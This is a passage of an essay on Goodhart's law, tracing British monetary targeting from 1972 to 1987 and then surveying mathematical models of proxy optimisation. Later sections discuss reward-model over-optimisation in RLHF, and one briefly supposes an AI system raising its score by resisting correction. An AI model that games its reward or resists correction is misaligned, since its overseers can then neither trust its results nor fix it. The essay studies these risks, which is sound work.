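# Goodhart's law and reliance on one measure or one interpretation of a complex system

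## Proxies, goals and interpretations

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 while advising the Bank of England on monetary policy, and writers on education, health care, research assessment and machine learning have since used it. People who run an economy, a hospital or a school system can seldom observe everything they care about, so they act on indicators that stand in for it and interpret those indicators using some account of how the system works. The indicator can stop tracking what it stood for, and the account can be wrong. Both problems occurred in Britain's attempt to steer its economy by the money supply, which prompted Goodhart's remark.

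### British monetary targets, 1972 to 1987

Statisticians use several measures of money, some broader than others. M0 covers notes, coin and the balances that banks keep at the Bank of England. M1 covers currency held by the public plus deposits that customers can withdraw on demand. M3 adds other bank deposits, and £M3 ("sterling M3") is M3 without deposits in foreign currency. British governments set targets for M3 from 1972 and for £M3 from December 1976.

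In the 1960s officials had paid little attention to any of these. That changed when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached credit conditions to its loans. According to the historian Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, the Bank set up an internal group in October 1968 to test whether the public's demand for money was stable. The group found that velocity, the ratio of total spending in the economy to the money stock, was "fairly stable". In the group's final report, written in 1970, Goodhart and Andrew Crockett added that changes in the money stock had come before changes in money incomes, and they treated a consistent lead as prima facie evidence of causation.

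Edward Heath's Conservative government acted on this in 1971. It scrapped the ceilings on bank lending and proposed to control broad money through interest rates instead. In March 1972 the Bank calculated from its equations that M3 would have to grow by 20 per cent to accommodate the Budget, and the Chancellor accepted that figure as an unpublished target. M3 grew by 27 per cent. By December 1973, when ministers in effect abandoned the policy, it had grown by 72 per cent, and in July 1975 inflation was above 25 per cent.

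Most retellings understate how hard it is to tell whether the target itself broke the regularity. Heath resisted the higher interest rates that control required, so the authorities put little pressure on M3 in those two years. Banks had also begun to decide on their lending first and then bid for large wholesale deposits to fund it, as Hotson (2010) explains in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*. Broad money included those deposits, while M1 mostly excluded them and kept a steadier relation to money incomes through the 1970s. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person account, Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom would have disturbed any such relationship, but recalls that, across countries, the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. The British contrast between M3 and M1 fits that pattern, but it fits equally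 well with the simpler explanation that lifting the lending ceilings would have disrupted M3 whether or not anyone had targeted it.

Targets returned in 1976, this time in public. Needham's figures for growth over each financial year show how they fared:

| Year | Measure | Objective (%) | Outturn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | M3 | 20 | 27 |
| 1973/74 | M3 | not more than 15 | 25 |
| 1975/76 | M3 | below growth of money GDP (26) | 9 |
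| 1976/77 | £M3 | 9–13 | 8 |
| 1977/78 | £M3 | 9–13 | 16 |
| 1978/79 | £M3 | 8–12 | 11 |

The sources disagree about why a government would return to a measure that had just failed. The Bank of England's *Some aspects of UK monetary policy*, from 1984, attributes the decision to a belief that velocity would be reasonably stable and predictable. Hotson, who worked at the Bank as a junior economist, denies that the targets were based on any such equation, and cites a 1977 internal note in which two colleagues reported finding no simple one for M3. £M3 did have an accounting link with the government's deficit. Its growth equals public borrowing, minus government bonds sold outside the banks, plus sterling bank lending, plus flows from abroad. A limit on £M3 therefore put pressure on public spending. Kit McMahon, a Bank director, wrote in 1975 that a published target would put "a tighter rope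 round the Chancellor's neck". Needham, working from the archives, agrees with Hotson, and *The long road to 1981*, which also draws on official papers, stresses the wish to placate financial markets. The archival evidence seems stronger, since the Bank's statement came eight years after the event.

Margaret Thatcher's government went furthest, setting four years of falling target ranges for £M3 growth in its Medium-Term Financial Strategy of March 1980, beginning at 7 to 11 per cent. In June it abolished the "corset", a scheme that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks had been avoiding the corset by routing loans through the bill market and their overseas branches, which kept them out of £M3. When the scheme ended, this lending returned to the measure, and £M3 rose by 5 per cent in July alone. Policy looked loose by £M3 but tight by other measures. Interest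 rates had reached 17 per cent in November 1979, and the pound was very strong. In the recession that had begun in 1979, output fell by 5.9 per cent and manufacturing output by 15 per cent. Needham blames monetary policy for most of the slump, with smaller parts for oil prices and the 1979 Budget. Ministers cut interest rates twice in 1980 while £M3 was above its target range.

In the Budget speech of March 1981, the Chancellor still used £M3 as his yardstick because of its close links with public spending and borrowing (Hansard, 1981). A year later, a single target range covered three aggregates, one narrow and two broad (Fforde, *Setting monetary objectives*, 1982). In an October 1986 lecture, the Governor of the Bank said that velocity had risen fairly consistently from the end of the war to 1979, apart from 1971–73, and had then fallen by an average of 4 per cent a year (Bank of England,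 *Financial change and broad money*, 1986). The government had met two of its last six annual targets for £M3, one of them only after raising the range. Over the same period, inflation had fallen from a peak above 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

The government abandoned the broad money target in 1987 and began to shadow the Deutschmark. Hotson dates the end of published monetary targets to that year, although the Budget speech in Hansard (1987) still contains a range of 2 to 6 per cent for M0. *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker, 2018) describes how Britain moved to targeting inflation itself after the link with the Deutschmark also collapsed. *Models of Central Banking* (Allen, 2022) describes the arrangement embodied in the Bank of England Act 1998, in which the government sets the inflation target each year and the Bank pursues it mainly through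 short-term interest rates.

### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He has since called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. A 1984 version, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, omits "tend to".

Most people now know Goodhart's law in different words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote this in *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the audit of British universities. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had put it in similar terms a year earlier. Her example was the examination, which separates students less well as a certain performance comes to be expected.

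Strathern's version fits examinations, but as a general statement it mentions only the measure, so a reader can't tell what the measure was supposed to be good for. Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities, such as M3 and money incomes, and people who try to change one by changing the other. In 1973, M3 had stopped giving officials the information they wanted about future spending, but nobody complained that the Bank had miscounted deposits. Strathern's version also turns a tendency into a rule, which, taken literally, implies that every target is a bad one.

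The economics writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, interprets the law as being about policy based on proxy measures of a complex system's internal states, which people cannot observe directly. He objects to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. His counterexample is a thermostat, which both measures and targets the temperature of a room. The temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls because there is no second quantity from which it could diverge. He gives the count of infections in a campaign against smallpox as another example. Davies wrongly names M0 as the aggregate whose relation to prices and activity broke down, though this does not affect his argument. The economic histories are clear that it was M3 and then £M3, and the Bank had rejected control of the monetary base privately in 1977 and publicly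 in 1979.

His advice, that a target should be the thing one cares about, is harder to follow than the thermostat example suggests. If the installer puts the sensor next to the radiator, its reading becomes a proxy for the room's temperature, and the room stays cold. Inflation targeting, which Davies offers as the modern solution, has a similar difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues report an argument by Goodhart and Haizhou Huang that interest rates affect prices only after long lags, so the central bank must in practice aim at its forecast of inflation. That forecast is also a proxy, and its accuracy depends on the model used to produce it.

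Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is one of two related ideas from the same years that often appear under Goodhart's name. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Its earliest versions date from 1969, so it probably came first. It also covers damage to the process itself, which Goodhart's sentence does not.

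In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adjust their behaviour when the policy changes. Goodhart regards this argument, known as the Lucas critique, as the core of his own law, and credits Lucas with the deeper analysis. He considers his law somewhat more general because it also covers authorities who set a target and then change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

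### The terms, in the monetary case

The *goal* is what the person or institution acting on the system cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. British governments wanted low inflation in a growing economy, though Heath plainly cared more about growth. The *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in place of the goal, here the growth of £M3.

The *discrepancy* is the difference between the two, and for money and prices it has a simple form. Let M be the stock of money, V its velocity, P the price level and Q real output. Since velocity is by definition total spending divided by money, MV = PQ. In growth rates, which lower-case letters denote, this is approximately m + v = p + q. The discrepancy between money growth and inflation is then

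m − p = q − v.

If output grows by 3 per cent a year and velocity rises by 2 per cent, the discrepancy between money growth and inflation is 1 point. Money growth of 9 per cent, the middle of the 1980 range, then goes with inflation of 8 per cent. If velocity instead falls by 4 per cent a year, as the Governor found it had, the discrepancy becomes 7 points and the same money growth goes with inflation of 2 per cent. Policymakers can allow for a large discrepancy if it is steady. This was difficult in the 1980s because velocity had changed direction and nobody could say where it would go next.

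*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people search, select or change their options to raise the proxy, or in this case to hold its growth down. The Bank exerted almost none when it plotted M1 in its quarterly bulletin as a secondary indicator, but a good deal through the corset, which produced lending that £M3 did not count. This difference explains how the Governor could question the broad money target in 1986 and, in the same lecture, warn that it would be just as unwise to ignore broad money. The economist Tim Congdon has likewise argued against the view that unstable demand for money made the aggregates uninformative.

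Writers on the subject also use the term *proxy failure* for cases in which raising the proxy lowers the goal. In most of the British record, the number merely stopped being informative. Britain came closest to proxy failure in the winter of 1979–80, when the authorities raised interest rates to bring £M3 back under control and helped to deepen a recession.

An *interpretation* is an account of how a system works, including what its indicators mean and what an intervention would do. People in Britain interpreted the same figures in several ways. Followers of Milton Friedman could see the monetary surge of 1972–73 as causing the inflation of 1975 after a delay. The Treasury blamed rising costs, above all wages, and favoured limits on pay. McMahon saw £M3 as a means of disciplining the Chancellor. Nigel Lawson, who largely wrote the 1980 strategy, thought a published path for money would work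 through confidence and expectations. Goodhart's finding that the short-run equations had failed does not settle which interpretation was right about the longer run.

A *complex system* has many interacting parts, and its response to an intervention cannot be inferred from any one of them, so it can be interpreted in several ways. The Governor traced the whole fall in the velocity of £M3 to companies and to financial institutions other than banks. Anyone looking only at households would have seen almost no sign of it. Hotson adds that the exchange rate was a main channel of British monetary policy, and that the Bank's economists had no usable model of it.

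### How the two errors are connected

People trust a proxy because they interpret the system in a way that implies the proxy tracks the goal. The M3 target of 1972 depended on three claims: that the demand for money was stable, that money moved incomes and did not merely precede them, and that interest rates could control the money stock. Without those claims, a 20 per cent rise in bank deposits is only a fact about banks. An error in the interpretation therefore affects the choice of proxy. The proxy can then make the error harder to detect, because officials who watch one number will notice mainly what changes it. In 1980, £M3 reflected the return of lending to the banks much more clearly than the failure of manufacturers.

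The errors are still distinct, because a wrong interpretation can do harm with no metric involved. In June 1979 the government made a revenue-neutral switch, cutting income tax and raising value added tax. Treasury economists estimated that this would shrink the economy by 1.7 per cent, more than all the growth they had expected that year. According to Needham, ministers overlooked the fact that households tend to draw on savings when direct tax rises but cut their spending when prices rise. This mistake about household behaviour did not come from chasing an indicator.

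A proxy can also fail even when the people in charge understand the system well. Needham writes that the designers of the corset knew its effect on £M3 was only cosmetic, and they could describe how lending bypassed it. Their knowledge did not make the statistic more informative. Evasion of this kind is one of four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished, and the other three can occur without anyone gaming the measure. Better understanding therefore helps in choosing a proxy but does not, on its own, make it safe to optimize hard for one.

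Several kinds of evidence can help establish how often either error occurs and under what conditions. A case history can show what people knew and why they acted. For example, only the archives reveal that officials in 1976 had no equation for £M3. But a case history cannot show what would have happened if Britain had lifted its lending ceilings without setting a target. Statistical studies of many schools, hospitals or firms come closer to that comparison, and the stakes in them are real, but institutions that adopt a target tend to differ in other ways from those that do not. Experiments can show that a target caused a change by assigning it at random, but they usually involve short, simplified tasks. With a learning system, experimenters can also raise the pressure gradually and measure the goal separately at each step. Mathematical results establish when a proxy must fail, or cannot fail,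 under certain assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold.

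## Mathematical results on optimising a proxy

Mathematical models of Goodhart's law describe what happens to a goal as someone optimises a proxy for it more and more strongly. In some models the goal keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy. In others it levels off, or rises and then falls, occasionally to below its starting level. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about the discrepancy between proxy and goal, so anyone who applies one to a school or a central bank has to check whether its assumptions hold there.

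### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and instead permits only those states of a system that score above some threshold on a proxy. They distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the statistical relation between the two:

- *Regressional*: choosing a high score also means choosing a high error. The candidate with the best exam mark probably had some luck on the day.
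- *Extremal*: a relation that held in ordinary conditions fails at extreme values. A rule that links wind speed to height near the ground misleads above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own action changes the relation. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises scores without anyone learning more.
- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own respond to the proxy. British banks did so when they routed lending around the corset.

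Regressional and extremal failures can occur when the regulator only selects among existing options. An extremal failure often begins with a simplification, such as fitting a straight line to a relation that curves slightly. The line works well over the observed range, but selection then moves the system to values where the curve matters. Causal failure requires an intervention, but it can happen without a mistake. For example, someone who builds many windmills in a windy place slows the wind there, and may know this in advance.

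People can also exploit a proxy without tampering with it. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy is the regulator's goal plus noise centred on zero. An agent who knows this moves first and keeps only the states in which the noise multiplied by the agent's own goal is large. Over all states, that product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, because the noise is negative as often as positive. But the regulator then selects high proxy scores, which favours states with positive noise. In the states the agent has kept, positive noise goes with a high value of the agent's goal, so the regulator ends up selecting partly for what the agent wants.

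### Selection with normal error

Regressional failure is the easiest of the four to calculate. Let G be an option's value for the goal, S its score on the proxy, and D the discrepancy, so that S = G + D. Suppose G and D are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone examines a set of options and picks the one with the highest S.

Since G and D have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The best of 100 options scores about 3.55 on the proxy and about 1.77 on the goal. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.45 and 2.72. Searching harder still pays, but half of the apparent gain is error. A person who could see the goal directly would have reached 2.51 and 3.85, so in this model the imperfect proxy forfeits about 29 per cent of the available gain at either level of search. More generally, the expected goal at a score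 of s is

E[G | S = s] = s × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(D)).

If the error has three times the variance of the goal, only a quarter of the score is real.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Here the shortfall is unavoidable but predictable, because someone who knows the two variances can halve the winning score to get an unbiased forecast of the goal. This correction doesn't change which option wins, and that option is still the best choice on the evidence. With normally distributed error, Goodhart's law therefore makes optimisation inefficient and may disappoint people, but it gives no reason to stop optimising.

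The split is even because the normal curve falls so quickly. The probability density of a pair (g, d) is proportional to exp(−(g² + d²)/2). An option can score 6 with 3 from each part, which gives an exponent of −9, or with 0 from the goal and 6 from error, which gives −18. The even split is therefore about 8,000 times as likely. Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that a very high score is most likely to come from a compromise between the two parts, because an extreme value of either one alone is so rare.

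### Selection with heavy-tailed error

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Here the goal is unchanged, but the error is heavy-tailed, and the probability that it exceeds d is 1/d³ for any d above 1. Its variance is 0.75, smaller than that of the normal error, so the proxy's correlation with the goal is slightly higher, at 0.76 instead of 0.71. Anyone choosing between the two proxies by their correlation with the goal would pick this one. The following averages show the effect of tighter selection.

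| Options kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 per cent | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Top one in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The gain vanishes because, with the heavy-tailed error, a mediocre option is almost as likely as a good one to pass a high threshold. An option with goal value g passes a threshold of s if its error exceeds s − g. With normal error and a threshold of 10, an option worth 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as an option worth 0. With the heavy-tailed error, it is only (10/9)³, or about 1.37, times as likely, and at a threshold of 100 the ratio falls to 1.03. In the limit, the chosen options are a random draw with respect to the goal.

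Thomas and Kwa state this in general form for independent goal and error. If the error is heavy-tailed in a suitable technical sense and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its unselected average as the selection threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without bound. They warn that a toy model with normal distributions, which many people use by default, can give the wrong qualitative answer.

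El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum and follow the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring fraction of options. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* when it turns negative, so that further optimisation is harmful. Which form occurs depends on the tails:

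| Goal | Error | Result as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation becomes exactly zero; the goal reaches a plateau |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation goes to zero, very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Correlation turns negative; the goal rises and then falls |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Correlation goes to one |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Correlation turns negative |

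The correlation is negative, even though a higher goal value adds to the score, because a power-law error that exceeds a given level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. In the example above, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass the threshold of 10, and the options that pass have an average error of 15. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass have an average error of 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

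El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. With a power-law error and a bounded goal, selection becomes unsafe when the fraction kept is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, one should keep at least the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99, at least the top 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for one combination of distributions. In another of the paper's examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the ratio is 1 in 256 and the strong form appears only at about the top one in four million. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.99, the proxy loses its information at around one option in 50 billion, by their approximation.

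If the error is independent of the goal, over-optimisation is "harmful" only in that it can lose everything moderate optimisation had gained. A higher goal value never reduces an option's chance of passing the threshold, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as a random draw. In the bounded-goal example, the goal falls from its peak only as far as the average of unselected options.

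A common safeguard in machine learning does not remove the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a second model that predicts human ratings. They usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution is from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that loosening the penalty allows arbitrarily high true utility if the error is light-tailed, but that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

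A short calculation shows how such policies can get a high reward despite the penalty. Suppose that outputs with an error above R have probability 1/R³ under the original model, and a new policy shifts a small probability p onto them. The reward rises by at least roughly pR, while the divergence is at most 3p × ln R. With R at one million and p at one in a thousand, the reward rises by at least roughly 1,000 for a divergence of about 0.04. The other 999 outputs in a thousand are unchanged, so the true value barely moves. This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

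### When the error depends on the goal

Thomas and Kwa concede that independence, though a convenient assumption, fails in practice. More elaborate plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, so both goal and error can vary more among them. A reader's comment on their essay goes further, arguing that people choose a proxy because it works in familiar conditions, and that elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or inversely related to it. A smile on a human-looking face usually indicates a happy human, but it would indicate nothing in a world full of lifelike dummies. This kind of error is another case of the extremal mechanism rather than random noise.

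If the error can depend on the goal, optimising the proxy can make the goal arbitrarily worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, so an ordinary check for bias would find none. However, the error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. As selection tightens, more of the top scores come from the region with the heaviest tail, and the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity.

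El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a less contrived example, a small simulation in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designers judge candidate algorithms using a model of the user that has the correct intrinsic preference but greatly underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The candidate with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best available true value was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show how an error of interpretation can produce the dangerous kind of discrepancy, since the designers measured the right thing but misjudged how the user would respond.

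Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse two kinds of dependence. In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for that of the discrepancy and c for their covariance. For a high threshold s,

E[G | S > s] ≈ s × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the goal rises by about 0.67 for every unit of proxy if the covariance is zero, 0.62 if it is 0.3 and 0.78 if it is −0.3. In all three cases, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero while the goal keeps growing, a combination Majka and El-Mhamdi call *benign*. A falling correlation among top scorers is therefore an unreliable sign that selection has stopped working. It can fall because those scores are all nearly the same, which leaves little variation to correlate.

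Their result assumes that the goal has a larger variance than the discrepancy. Without that condition, the goal can fall on average as the proxy rises. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each one-unit increase in the proxy lowers the goal by a quarter of a unit on average. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the outset, which anyone with ordinary data on both could see. So in the jointly normal case, the relationship between proxy and goal under mild conditions is a fair guide to the relationship under extreme ones.

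In the second case, the goal is exponentially distributed and the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, but the discrepancy is large only when the goal is close to zero. The expected goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, and it falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the models in which the goal and discrepancy are independent. It happens because, with a lighter tail, an error of a given size occurs only at even lower values of the goal. The heaviness of the tail therefore matters less than which options have the extreme errors.

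In the 2024 paper, the strong form meant a negative correlation among top scorers, while in the 2025 paper it meant that the expected goal goes to its lowest possible value. The rise and fall with a bounded goal and an independent power-law error is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

The selection models explain little about where a discrepancy comes from. Often, the proxy leaves out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for the human, and each feature has a minimum level. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so lowering one always frees resources to raise another.

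Their first theorem is that if the robot keeps improving its proxy objective and settles in a final state, every unmentioned feature ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

In one example, a content platform cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best allocation gives 5 to each, for a true value of 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.07 to each of those and, if no feature can go below zero, nothing to the other two, for a true value of about 14.1.

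A feature at its floor does not always cause a large loss of true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the loss from optimising any incomplete proxy can be made arbitrarily large, by setting the floor of an unmentioned feature low enough, if and only if a compactness condition holds. For every level of true utility, the set of states that the resource limit allows at or above that level must be closed, and every feature must be bounded above and below within it.

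The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem and disputes that compactness explains proxy failure. His example has two features, say happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of a feature requires twice as many resources as the one before. The proxy counts only x, so optimising it drives y to 0 and x to log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

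| State | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| First possible start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Second possible start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second start, after all spare resources go to x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy optimum is worse than doing nothing for someone who begins at (3, 3), but slightly better for someone who begins at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The floor at zero protects the second person. If y could fall to −10, x would still stay below 4.33, and the true value would end near −5.7. The second theorem therefore describes how bad the outcome would be if floors were low, which they may not be in a given case.

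Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Passing the true value through an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 preserves the ranking of all states, and optimising the same proxy still leads to the same extreme state, but compactness no longer holds. This seems a decisive objection to treating compactness as the general explanation.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is at its maximum, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Together with the first theorem, it implies that optimising the proxy misses the true optimum. *Actual Balance* is stricter: some unmentioned feature must be above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor must be worse than the start. It implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at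 the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 has a true utility above 4.25, but fails at (2, 2).

The two conditions correspond to two kinds of loss, one relative to the true optimum and the other relative to the starting point. Optimising the proxy gives a true value 2.40 below the true optimum. Compared with the starting point, it lowers the true value by 1.75 from (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2). Discovering and maximising the true value is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.40 units of value.

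Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the first theorem establishes which state the optimiser ends up in and the condition adds that this state is worse than the current one. The condition is still useful because people can check whether the system already contains a good deal of something valuable that the proxy omits, and whether losing all of it would outweigh any gain in what the proxy measures. It also assumes less about value than compactness does, since it requires only a ranking of states. Neth uses the result to explain why it is often bad when people let a simple metric replace their richer values, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

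The first theorem applies only under two assumptions. The first is that optimisation runs to completion, and Neth acknowledges that the theorem does not show how soon the decline begins. The second is that cutting a feature the proxy omits always frees resources, which can be false when features support each other. For example, a school that lets its pupils go hungry may save money but lower its test scores, in which case optimising for scores alone would preserve the meals.

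### Measured and unmeasured work

Tasks can compete in a similar way for a person's limited effort. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and, as the school asks, spends 20 on exam preparation and 20 on encouraging curiosity. If the value of the week is the square root of the product of these two figures, that value is 20. The school can measure exam results but not curiosity, and it introduces a bonus for results.

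If the teacher finds an hour of either task equally tiring, even a small bonus gives the teacher a reason to spend every hour on exam preparation. The teacher may now work 45 hours, all on exams, and the value of the week is zero. Strong pay for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one, so under these assumptions the best bonus is none, even if the measure of exam results is perfectly accurate.

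The result is less stark if each task becomes more tiring the longer one does it. A bonus then moves only some of the hours, and a weak one may be worth having. The result can even reverse if work on the measured task makes the other task easier. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the work between employees. If one does the measurable work and another does the rest, a strong bonus for the first doesn't draw effort away from the other work. In this model, an employer can therefore address the problem without a better measure, by weakening incentives or dividing the work differently.

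### Changing the proxy and stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the objective. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At the state (4, 2) in Neth's example, a unit of resources spent on y yields four times as much true utility as a unit spent on x. If the proxy always includes the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds the others constant, resources move only from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive. Given compactness, the state of the world then converges to the true optimum.

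Neth replies that calculating sensitivities requires measuring every feature and the true utility, and someone who could do that would not need a proxy. Holding the unmentioned features constant is also hard if nobody can observe them. He accepts the weaker claim that revising a proxy can help. Using several proxies together, as machine-learning researchers do with ensembles of reward models, can also help, but all of them may omit the same unmeasurable feature.

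Stopping early requires less knowledge, because one only has to notice when the true value starts to fall. Suppose the optimiser in the example starts at (2, 2) and spends the spare resources first. The true value rises from 4 to 6 at (4, 2), then falls as the optimiser gives up two units of y for a quarter of a unit of x. Stopping at (4, 2) keeps the gain of 2 and is not far short of the best possible value, 6.64. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues have proposed a stopping rule of this type for reinforcement learning.

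Neth considers this the more plausible remedy, particularly in public policy, but gives several reasons for doubt. The true value may fall from the first step, so stopping only limits the loss. Harm may appear long after the decision that caused it. Institutions may have legal reasons to continue, and with an AI system, the method assumes that people can still switch the system off. Even when everyone can see a decline, as in the British recession of 1980, it may partly have other causes.

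### Whether the breaking point can be located in advance

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the tail results to argue that optimisation of general-purpose AI must have a principled limit. They argue that developers cannot specify mathematically what they want, so the tail of the discrepancy is unknowable and nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for such systems.

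This is false as a general claim about proxies. If the proxy and the goal never differ by more than a known amount B in either direction, the option with the highest proxy score is guaranteed to be within 2B of the best option's value for the goal, however hard anyone searches. People who know the structure of a problem can also calculate the turning point, as in Neth's example. The claim must therefore depend on people having neither a useful limit on the error in AI systems nor a reliable model of how it arises.

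A goal may also be knowable even if no one can write it down. A patient can say whether a treatment helped without being able to define health in an equation. If people can judge how well individual options meet the goal, even slowly and expensively, they can sample some options and study directly how the proxy differs from the goal.

Maier and colleagues are right, though, that sampling gives little protection against rare errors, whatever the distribution, because data gathered under weak selection cannot exclude errors that only strong selection will find. Suppose that, in the earlier model with normal goal and normal error, a fault affects one option in 100,000 and raises its score by 20. An audit that measures the true value of 10,000 options has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Someone who picks the best of 10,000 will usually get a sound option worth about 2.7. Someone who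 picks the best of 300,000 will nearly always get a faulty one, and the average value drops to about 0.7. A typical audit would give no sign that selection starts to fail somewhere between 10,000 and 300,000 options.

Maier and colleagues' further claim, that the strong form is the likely default, has less support. They hold that avoiding it requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. But in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a uniform goal and an exponential error, the discrepancy has the thicker tail and the goal only reaches a plateau. When the error is independent of the goal, the outcome is also never worse than a random choice. An argument for severe harm therefore needs a reason why the largest errors would occur on the worst options. Maier and colleagues offer one, that a capable system could raise its score by resisting correction. This is a claim about how AI systems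 behave, which the tail theorems neither prove nor refute.

With the faulty options, not knowing the breaking point beforehand matters little, because anyone who checks the winner before acting on it will discover the fault. Maier and colleagues expect the harm to be irreversible, in which case discovering it afterwards is no use. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But nobody can be sure that a chosen limit lies below the breaking point without being able to locate it, and setting any margin requires at least an estimate of where it is.

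Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more formally for a limit. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. They compare two baselines. The first is the best result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the result of competently maximising an objective unrelated to those wishes, such as a superintelligent robot rearranging the world to suit a random scoring of camera images. They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

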